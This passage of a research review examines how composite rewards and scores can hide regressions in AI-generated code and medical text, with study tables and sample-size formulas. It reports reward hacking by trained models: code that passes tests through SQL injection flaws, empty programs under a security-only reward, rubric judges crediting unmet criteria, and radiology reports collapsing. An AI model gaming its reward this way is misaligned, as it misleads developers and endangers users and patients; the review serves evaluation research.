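The worst result was on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, where the analyzer loop lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points compared with a single answer. The loop has a correctness gate, but a revision can pass the few example tests in the prompt and still fail the hidden ones.

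The next table compares that result with two newer sets of tasks. The contests all took place after the four models' training data ended. DeepSWE has 113 long tasks in real repositories. Its developers kept the tasks private until July 2026, about a month after the training data for Opus 5.5 ended.

| Model | HumanEval+, one answer | HumanEval+, loop | New contests, one answer | New contests, loop | DeepSWE, one run | DeepSWE, loop |
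|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 84.9% | 21.9% | 22.7% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 86.1% | 27.7% | 28.5% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2% | 84.1% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 10.2% | 9.4% |

On the new contests, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which the models have probably seen in training. If a model remembers a correct solution, almost any request to revise it can only do harm. The scores also started close to 100%, so they had far more room to fall than to rise.

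This means the argument that cleaning up code breaks it can no longer rely on its strongest figure, because a drop on memorized problems is weak evidence of what happens when a programmer asks for something new.

The contest results aren't conclusive, though, because a model that solves few problems has few correct programs to break. If revision broke one working program in ten, the larger Gemma model would lose almost 10 points on HumanEval+ but less than 3 on the contests, a drop that could easily go unnoticed. Opus 5.5 is the better test because it would lose 7 points on the contests at that rate, and it gained 2 instead.

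On DeepSWE, by contrast, the loop usually lowered scores. Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, and 11 of the 13 models that Kadam tried scored lower with the loop than with a single run. Nine points is only about ten tasks, and all the models faced the same 113, so the 11 results aren't independent. Still, the tasks were new, and they resemble professional programming more than contest problems do. The loop probably doesn't harm short, self-contained programs, but it may harm changes to large ones.

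### Training on tests alone

Most of those techniques leave the model's parameters unchanged, but the clearest regression comes from an experiment that changed them. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of a Qwen2.5 coding model with different rewards. In one set of tasks, SafeSQL, the model writes programs that look things up in a database. The danger is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command where the program expects ordinary input. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on 85 test tasks.

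| Reward | Passed all tests | No injection flaw detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55 | 75 | 50 |
| Tests only | 74 | 5 | 3 |
| Security only | 54 | 85 | 54 |
| Tests and security | 73 | 85 | 73 |

Training on tests alone produced 19 more working programs, raising the pass rate from 65% to 87%, but almost every program now had a detectable flaw. A developer who watched only the pass rate would have missed the flaws. The two smaller models followed the same pattern, with programs free of detected flaws falling from 46 to 4 and from 39 to 7. Presumably, pasting the user's input straight into the database command was an easy way to pass the tests, so training made this practice more common.

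The damage was much smaller on a broader set of security tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 30% to 78% while the share of programs without a detected flaw fell from 39% to 35%. On a third set, maintainability hardly changed. Training on tests alone can therefore make one kind of flaw much worse while barely affecting another.

The remedy was a plain weighted sum:

reward = α × (1 if the detector finds no flaw, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of tests passed)

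Programs that don't run get −1. The researchers say they average the two parts, so α is one half. A secure program that fails every test then earns 0.5, the same as an insecure program that passes them all. The model learned both to write secure code and to pass the tests, though in principle it could have learned only one. This result strongly supports the simplest response to a loss the reward doesn't measure, which is to add a term for it.

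The tests were also necessary. In early experiments that rewarded only security, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

The same detector supplied the reward and graded the final programs, which seriously weakens this evidence. The perfect score of 85 shows only that the model learned to satisfy the detector. The detector is also designed to catch as many flaws as possible, so some of its warnings may be false alarms.

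Kadam's experiments provide a partial check, because one of the ten techniques follows Yao and colleagues in training with both tests and analyzers. This technique and the reference method both kept the best of four programs. On the two Gemma models, the training cut maintainability warnings by about a third compared with best-of-four alone. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 1 and 3 points on CWEval. On BaxBench, it fell by 2 points for one model and rose by 1 for the other. Nearly all the differences on measures that the training didn't optimize were within the margin of error. The training evidently did little damage, but much of its apparent benefit may be a drop in reported warnings without a matching improvement in the code.

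### Shorter programs that fail more tests

Adding a term to the reward can also hurt a quality that the reward already measures. Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and gave equal weight in the reward to passing the tests and being concise. The pass rate fell by about a quarter, from 0.565 to 0.424, as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

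This run shows a clear regression in correctness, but it is a poor example of a total hiding one. With equal weights, the total fell from 0.78 to 0.64, so a developer who looked at it would have noticed that something was wrong. Conciseness was scored against a moving target, as in the summarization run, so its score fell from 1.0 to 0.864 even though the programs became far shorter. With a fixed length limit, the conciseness score might have risen enough to hide the loss in correctness.

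This was a single run of a very small model, and the covariance law doesn't explain the fall. Still, the run shows that the pass rate can itself get worse, even though it is usually the part of the score that hides declines elsewhere.

### Counting only code that is secure and works

Separate scores for security and function can mislead even when both are accurate. If 60 of 100 programs work and 60 are secure, anywhere from 20 to 60 could be both working and secure. A joint measure counts this overlap. It also gives no credit to an empty program, which is secure but does nothing.

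*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeCoder, an earlier method that trains models on examples of secure code, raised a Qwen2.5 model's security rate from 75.9% to 87.2% on one benchmark. But on another, the share of the model's C and C++ programs that were both correct and secure fell from 28.9% to 19.2%.

The paper's method rewards the particular tokens that make a program safe, such as a check on the user's input, instead of giving the whole program one score. With this method, the same model reached 88.7% on the security rate and 38.5% on the joint measure. Standard reinforcement learning reached 84.5% and 26.9%, so it also improved the security rate while the joint measure fell. The new method first trains the model to find and repair flaws, so the token rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

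*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures functionality and security together using the effective safety rate. This rate multiplies each program's functionality score by 1 if the program is secure and by 0 if it isn't, then averages the results. A secure program that passes half its tests therefore counts as half a success. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on one of the paper's two security benchmarks, where a judge model scored functionality.

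| Training | Secure | Function score | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.5% | 54.3% | 32.0% |
| ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 16.1% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 39.4% | 24.3% |
| Vulnerability reward model | 69.4% | 56.5% | 37.3% |

All three methods made the model's code more secure by a similar amount. Two of them did it by making the code much less useful, which a security score alone would not show.

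The third method has a language model look for vulnerabilities, because conventional analyzers are slow and often can't handle fragments of code. Writing tests for 24,000 training tasks would also have cost too much, so the reward never runs the programs. It compares each one with the answer that the original model gave to the same task:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

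Format is worth 1 point and security 2. A program earns 1 point for length if it is no more than 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original answer, and loses 2 points if it is far outside that range. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, compares the structure of the two programs.

A correctly formatted, secure program of normal length that scores 0.8 for similarity gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An insecure program of normal length gets 2, and an empty one gets 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so leaving the program empty does not raise the reward. But a secure program that closely resembles the original answer can still get nearly the maximum reward even if it gives wrong results.

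The reward model also makes many mistakes. Across four detection benchmarks, it caught 81% of the vulnerable code, and about 41% of its warnings were false. These errors make the gains in the table more notable, since the benchmarks there used checks other than the reward model.

A joint measure can still hide a loss in one of its parts. When Wu and colleagues removed the similarity term, the effective safety rate rose by half a point, but function fell by 5.6 points. Someone who looked only at the joint measure would have dropped the term. On the other benchmark, a CodeLlama model trained with the full reward improved slightly on both security and function, but its effective safety rate fell from 19.0% to 18.1% because the improvements weren't in the same programs.

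A rise in a joint measure of security and function needs a similar check. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), models repair their own programs using tests they generated. Only 10 of the security improvements occurred without an improvement in function, so much of the apparent security gain came from getting broken code to run. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to avoid vulnerabilities. Reports should give the security, function and joint scores.

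### Newer models and more severe bugs

Developers choosing between an old model and a new one face a different comparison, because successive models differ in far more than their rewards. Sonar, a company that sells code analysis software, examined Java programs written by successive models. According to Kadam, a newer model passed more benchmark tests, but its programs had more severe bugs. In a related paper, the company found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of problems in the programs that passed.

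If the comparison is sound, it shows the pattern this report describes, and it concerns severity, which most studies ignore. But Sonar benefits if people believe that AI-written code needs more checking, and its own product found and graded the bugs. Kadam treats the analysis as background, not as evidence for or against any technique.

The difference in bugs may also be due to problem difficulty. A better model solves harder problems, and their solutions may have more serious bugs whoever writes them. Comparing the two models only on problems that both solve would largely remove this effect.

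In Kadam's own comparison of 13 current models, maintainability and security improved with capability. This makes a general decline unlikely, but it doesn't refute Sonar's findings, because some models may be exceptions to the trend and bugs can become more severe even as their number falls. On SusVibes, the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code for about four tasks in ten, so security remains poor even if it is improving.

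### What would settle the question for code

The most useful experiment would repeat the database study with larger models and better measurements. Researchers would train the same model several times with a reward based on tests alone, and several times with a reward that also includes a term for security. They would need to use tasks that the model can't have seen and judge security by attacking the programs, not with the analyzer used in training.

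For every task, the researchers should record whether the program works, whether it is secure, how fast it runs and how severe any flaw is. This would show whether a better joint score came from safer code or just from more working code. They should also give the original model as many attempts per task as the trained one. Kadam's results suggest that this would eliminate many apparent gains.

The experiment would also have to be much bigger than most. Eighty-five tasks were enough to reveal the fall from 75 flawless programs to 5, but researchers would need about 1,400 independent programs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of insecure programs from 30% to 35%. Comparing the models on the same tasks could reduce that number. Even an increase that small would matter to any company that generates code at scale, and most existing studies would miss it.

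## Evidence from medical text

In medical text, omissions and false statements can both harm patients, as when a discharge letter leaves out a penicillin allergy or invents a diagnosis. A total score can therefore hide serious harm if fewer omissions offset more false statements. The most detailed experiment on medical rubrics showed signs of this pattern, but in several others both kinds of error became less common.

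### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One set of runs used 12,519 medical questions and another used 19,806 science questions. Every question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics.

The researchers trained the model twice in each subject, medicine and science, and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but was not used in training. On the original model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of the criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

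This design separates two faults that both appear as a rising reward. If the judge misapplies the rubric, the panel will disagree with the judge about individual criteria. If the rubric is incomplete, the panel will prefer one answer when it uses the rubric and another when it doesn't.

### Credit for criteria the answers didn't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise when trained on medicine with the weak judge.

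Some of that rise could occur without any new exploitation, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's score for the medical model leveled off at about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. The model's HealthBench score also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, that score finished at 0.316.

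The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 of the wrong credits, and found three types of mistake in similar proportions:

- Partial answers (36%): the criterion asks for several things, and the answer supplies only some of them.
- Unstated content (35%): the judge credits a claim or an explanation that the answer never gives.
- Loose matching (29%): the answer covers the right topic but doesn't make the required claim.

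The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. In a medical answer, the first two types are omissions scored as complete coverage. A developer who saw only the rubric score would think the model had learned to include the missing warning.

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. Then they calculate how likely the model would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

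gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped closing around when the panel's score peaked, so developers could have used it, but not the weak judge's own reward, to decide when to stop training.

This check can't detect an incomplete rubric because it only measures how closely the model follows the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it graded without the rubric.

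### More complete and less accurate

The main comparison was between the original model and the model trained with the strong judge, on 500 medical questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

For the second comparison, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians.

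| Quality | Medical questions, before | Medical questions, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical questions, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and concision by 2.91. All three judges found losses in correctness, relevance and concision. The losses were smaller on HealthBench, where the official score rose 45%, from 0.212 to 0.308, even though the rating for factual correctness fell.

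Overall quality fell less with a stronger training judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model when the grading didn't use a rubric.

### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put much more weight on what to include than on what to avoid. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that reward avoiding something carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% didn't fit either group.

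| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids specified content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

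The first five types reward coverage. They also test accuracy to some extent, since the specific statements they require are usually medical facts. But once an answer contains those facts, adding a false statement lowers the score little or not at all. Baichuan-M3's predecessor had a similar problem.

Under this explanation, avoiding mistakes should carry more weight, but that change alone might not have been enough. The weighted share of inclusion criteria met rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the weighted share of avoidance criteria met fell by only 2.0. The avoidance criteria would have needed about 88% of the weight to stop the total from rising. They barely reflected the decline that the panel saw, so the rubrics probably needed better criteria as well as different weights. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing both changes but haven't done so.

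### More false claims, or less reliable ones?

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long as the original's, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. Longer answers contain more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. For a sample of 200 questions, the researchers compared how the rubric score and the claims in each answer changed during training. When answers to a question met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed almost no correlation with the criteria met (−0.01).

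The panel's instructions also based the factual correctness rating on the number of errors. An answer with one or two incorrect claims was supposed to get a 5, and one with three or four a 3. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false. An answer with 20 claims would then contain one false claim and score 5, while an answer with 60 would contain three and score 3, even though the error rate is the same. The instructions explicitly ranked a long list with several errors below a short answer with none.

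So the fall of 0.85 points doesn't show that the model's individual claims became less reliable. HealthBench's own criteria for correctness point the other way, since the trained model met 73.2% of them and the original met 68.5%. (Those criteria look for particular mistakes, so they can miss others.)

The 57 true claims in an answer don't help a patient who acts on one of the three false ones. The rise in false claims per answer is therefore a real harm to patients, which the extra true claims may or may not outweigh. The remedy depends on why false claims increased. If the answers are only longer, a length penalty or an instruction to be brief might remove most of the harm. If the claims are less reliable, the model needs to be trained with a reward based on their accuracy.

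The study's evidence on the cause is correlational, because nobody trained the same model on a more balanced rubric. Each configuration also ran only once, so the researchers can't say how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

Most importantly, language models did all the grading. The researchers compared their judges with medical and science experts on individual rubric criteria. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 and the strong training judge scored about 80, so the panel was no closer to the experts than the judge it was checking. The preference for the original model's answers came from grading without a rubric, which the researchers did not compare with expert grading.

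### Clinical notes with fewer errors of both kinds

Jhaveri and colleagues found no such trade-off with their claim-based reward for clinical notes. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 800 conversations between doctors and patients. The reward for each note was its F1 score multiplied by ten. They also tested the model on ACI-Bench, a set of conversations from a different source.

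| Test | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | None | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Same source | F1 reward | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Same source | F1 reward with gate | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| ACI-Bench | None | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench | F1 reward | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| ACI-Bench | F1 reward with gate | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

In the first test, unsupported claims fell from 15.6% to 10.1% of the claims in the notes, and omissions fell from 35.4% to 30.8% of the facts in the conversations.

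As the XSum collapse showed, F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so it discourages the most extreme shortcuts. A note with precision and recall of 0.75 has an F1 of 0.75. If precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.5, the plain average of the two stays at 0.75 but F1 drops to 0.67. A note that correctly gives one of the 40 facts it should contain, and nothing else, has a plain average of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.05.

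F1 is more sensitive to whichever of precision and recall is lower. At the model's starting point, precision was 0.844 and recall was 0.646, so one more point of recall raised F1 about 1.7 times as much as one more point of precision, a ratio equal to (0.844 / 0.646)². The reward could therefore have risen even if the model made somewhat more unsupported claims, as long as omissions fell enough. Precision and recall both improved, but F1 did not require both to.

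The gate in this study set the reward to zero when a note's F1 was below 0.6. It was meant to speed up training, and it produced similar results in two passes through the data instead of three. It doesn't limit either kind of error separately. A note with half its claims unsupported still passes if it covers three-quarters of the conversation, because its F1 is then exactly 0.6.

A note written from a conversation is also easier to check than a medical answer given from memory, since every true claim should have support in the conversation. That may be why this reward worked so well. The main weakness is that the same claim checker produced both the reward and the final scores. When GPT-5 compared the notes independently, it rated the trained model's notes better for completeness and brevity but the two models about equal on factuality, though it counted fewer invented statements and omissions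 in the trained model's notes.

### Health-SCORE

A rubric can also reward restraint directly. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar criteria from HealthBench's rubrics and condensed them into 29 general ones. One prohibits inventing clinical information, and another discourages long or redundant answers. A third requires an answer to be factually correct and complete enough to be helpful and safe, so completeness alone can't earn the point.

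A language model selects the criteria that apply to each question. A judge then gives the answer +1 for each desirable criterion it meets, −1 for each undesirable one and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of these scores. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.345 on HealthBench's health data tasks with the selected criteria, compared with 0.051 when all 29 criteria applied to every question.

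Yang and colleagues graded the trained models with HealthBench's original rubrics instead of their own. The 32-billion-parameter model improved on most of the benchmark's axes, including accuracy, completeness and instruction following, while communication quality stayed about the same. This is better evidence than the overall scores that Lan and colleagues reported for training on one axis at a time.

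The researchers also put the selected criteria in GPT-5's prompt without training it, and all five axes improved.

| Axis | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with Health-SCORE criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.644 | 0.686 |
| Completeness | 0.573 | 0.593 |
| Context awareness | 0.225 | 0.497 |
| Communication quality | 0.542 | 0.652 |
| Instruction following | 0.737 | 0.776 |

A second judge model gave very similar results. If a prompt can improve accuracy and completeness together, developers should try one before they train.

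In one example, a user asked for a structured note about a child with an ear infection. The original model added details of an ear examination that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum. After training, the model wrote a shorter note that kept to the facts the user had given.

Training with Health-SCORE cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and training on HealthBench's own rubrics cut it to 425. The second result fits poorly with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards including something. Rubrics that favor inclusion evidently don't always produce longer answers. The task may matter, since someone who wants their own information reformatted has little use for additional medical facts.

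The comparison isn't fully independent, because the 29 criteria came from the benchmark that graded the results. However, the method also did better than the other automated rubrics on CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with different rubrics.

### Radiology reports

Reports on chest X-rays allow a more direct comparison of rewards, because researchers can train the same model on several and measure all the results. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and writes reports. Four of their measures compare a generated report with a radiologist's:

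- RadGraph F1 measures the overlap in clinical findings and the relationships between them.
- CheXbert F1 measures agreement on a list of 14 labels, most of them conditions.
- GREEN uses a judge model to count matching findings and clinically significant errors.
- RadCliQ combines several measures so that the result agrees better with radiologists' judgments, and lower is better.

The two other rewards in the table, BERTScore and GLEU, measure similarity of meaning and wording.

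| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph F1 improved that measure by about one point and made every other measure worse. The reports shrank by more than half, which Gundersen and colleagues consider a strong sign of reward hacking. The other three rewards improved every measure and raised RadGraph F1 more than training on it did.

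Like Paulus and colleagues' experiment with news summaries, this result supports using a well-chosen single score, because RadCliQ, a composite reward, worked much better than one of its own components. The result also shows the risk of choosing a measure because it sounds clinical. GLEU, which only compares wording, was a safer reward than RadGraph F1, which seems more relevant to patients.

Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) reported a milder version of the same result in *REVA-PO*. Training on RadGraph F1 slightly improved other measures, but training on BLEU-4, which counts shared four-word sequences, improved them more. With BLEU-4, false findings and missed findings both became less common. The share of reported conditions that matched the radiologist's report rose from 52.6% to 56.9%, and the share of the radiologist's conditions that the model reported rose from 43.1% to 45.5%.

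Guo and colleagues also show that RadGraph F1 can score a jumble of repeated medical terms higher than a readable report, at 0.75 versus 0.50. They didn't see reports collapse during training, perhaps because their method kept the model closer to its starting point.

### Clinicians' counts, and what they leave out

All the results so far depend mainly on automatic measures. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had clinicians count the false or unsupported statements in summaries written for hospital patients. Two clinicians checked each summary without knowing which model had written it, and the team resolved any disagreements. Two clinicians also rated the summaries' quality from 1 to 5. In the table, consistency means agreement with the hospital record.

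| Model | False or unsupported statements | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 | 3.79 |
| Trained to imitate clinicians' summaries | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 | 3.75 |
| Trained to prefer corrected summaries | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.08 | 4.27 |

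Imitation training nearly doubled the number of false or unsupported statements but barely changed the average rating, because better coherence and fluency offset the loss of consistency. Unsupported medical conditions rose from 8 to 15, procedures from 2 to 11 and medications from 1 to 8. The model probably learned to add unsupported details because the clinicians it imitated had drawn on information outside the record it was given.

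This case shows that an average of clinicians' ratings can hide a worsening type of error as easily as an automatic score can, though the training didn't use a composite reward. GPT-5 also got a higher average rating than the original Llama model while making more false or unsupported statements.

The third model was trained on pairs of summaries, in which the preferred version was a revision that corrected errors flagged by an automatic detector. Its total error count fell by almost half, entirely because unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7. Statements that contradicted the record stayed at 8. Seethakantha and colleagues didn't count omissions, so the model may have avoided some errors by leaving information out, although its relevance rating rose.

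Other studies measure more categories but don't test the effect of training. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* rates completeness, correctness and patient safety separately. A model's notes scored slightly below physicians' notes on completeness (4.00 against 4.16) and further below on correctness (4.52 against 4.90). *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* measures omissions and hallucinations in advice on treating strokes. Dividing the work among several AI agents lowered omissions from 38.5% to 24.5% and hallucinations from 33.6% to 20.6%, but this changed the system around the model rather than the model's training.

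Evidence on the severity of errors is even scarcer. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies. Only one analyzed the risks to patients from the model's errors, and only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions or populations used to develop it.

None of these studies had clinicians count both omissions and false statements, and rate the severity of each, before and after training on a composite reward. Without those data, nobody can say whether a more complete answer with more false claims is better or worse for patients. The two medical models that Mahmoud and colleagues compared are a good place to start, because the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric conflicted on about 70% of the questions where both verdicts had a clear winner. As with summaries, the comparison should include answers of equal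 length from both models.

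## Can category scores be trusted enough to act on?

Splitting a reward, limiting an error rate and reporting by category all depend on counting each type of error separately. If a count is wrong, training may correct a fault the model doesn't have, or a hospital may refuse a good update. A larger test reduces sampling noise, the chance variation in which cases are included, but not bias in the checker.

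### How many cases it takes to detect a small rise

Suppose an update raises the share of summaries with a wrong drug dose from 2% to 3%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect such a change. If the two models are tested on separate cases, it reduces to

cases per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (old variance + new variance) / (change in rate)²

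The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change, known as 80% power. The variance of a yes-or-no error is its rate times one minus its rate, so the calculation is

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

Increases in rarer errors take far more summaries to detect. A rise from one wrong dose per 1,000 summaries to two, for example, would take about 23,500 summaries from each model.

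The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Twenty claims from one summary aren't independent if a summary with one mistake is likely to have others. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, on a reading test in which several questions share a passage. Bringing the error back down would take nine times as much data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

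Testing both models on the same cases usually helps, because cases that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. The comparison then depends on how many errors the update introduces and how many it fixes. All three rows below describe a rise from 2% to 3%.

| New errors | Repaired errors | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0% | 780 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1,560 |
| 2.9% | 1.9% | 3,800 |

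In the last row, the two models' errors are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. Developers can also sample several answers per case and average them. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the randomness in models' answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging it out can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than a single answer per case would.

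### Twenty categories at once

If 20 independent categories haven't changed and each gets a test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (Some of those would be false improvements. The chance of at least one false regression is about 40%.)

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each must meet a 0.25% threshold, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant after correction.

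But the correction makes real regressions harder to find. Detecting the rise from 2% to 3% would take about 7,300 cases per model instead of 3,800. Even without a correction, a test with 500 separate cases per model would miss that rise about five times in six, so a developer who reports "no significant decline" may simply have run too small a test.

### Agreeing on a margin in advance

Drug trials avoid this problem by setting the largest loss researchers would accept, which the European Medicines Agency calls the non-inferiority margin. A new treatment passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. The hospital's limit of one extra percentage point of unsupported claims, in the sample report earlier, is such a margin. Suppose the measured rise is 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +1.1. An ordinary test finds no decline, but the update still fails because the true rise could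 be more than one point. Smaller tests tend to give wider intervals, so under this rule they make an update less likely to pass, even though they make a decline harder to detect.

Technology companies use the same idea for guardrail metrics, which a product change must not damage. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at the music company Spotify. A team should release a change only if:

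- at least one metric it hoped to improve is significantly better
- every guardrail metric is within its margin
- no metric is significantly worse
- the experiment passes checks on its own validity, such as whether users were divided between the versions as planned

The guardrail tests need no Bonferroni correction. A version that worsens one category beyond its margin can pass them all only if that category's own test wrongly passes it, and adding more guardrails can't make that more likely. But each extra test is another chance to block a good version. If ten independent guardrail tests each have 80% power, a version that has harmed no category passes all ten less than 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

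Schultzberg and colleagues therefore raise the power of each test. To reach 80% power overall with ten guardrails, each test needs about 98%. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, that takes about 5,500 cases per model, instead of the 2,400 needed for 80% power per test. If only four categories can block a release, it takes about 4,500 cases.

The rule against significant declines is also useful because a large test can show that an error has become more common even when the increase is within the margin. These tests need a correction for how many are run, since each one can raise a false alarm. Small increases can also add up over time. Five updates that each add 0.8 points of unsupported claims could all pass a one-point margin, yet add four points in total. Developers can prevent this by comparing each new version with both its predecessor and a fixed older version.

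A margin is harder to choose than a significance level because someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* recommends starting with tests for significant declines, which need no margin. It reports that almost all teams switch to margins within a year.

### Errors made by the checker

These calculations assume that someone can recognize an error. With an imperfect checker,

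reported rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × share of correct claims wrongly flagged

Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 3% of supported ones. If 2% of claims are unsupported, it flags 4.5% of all claims, and almost two-thirds of those flags are wrong. If the true rate rises to 3%, the flagged rate rises to only 5.3%. Detecting that change takes about 12,400 independent claims per model, compared with 3,800 if the checker made no errors.

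The problem is worse if the new model's style makes the checker less accurate. If the true rate stays at 2% but the checker now wrongly flags 4% of supported claims, the reported rate rises to 5.5%, which looks like a larger regression than the real one.

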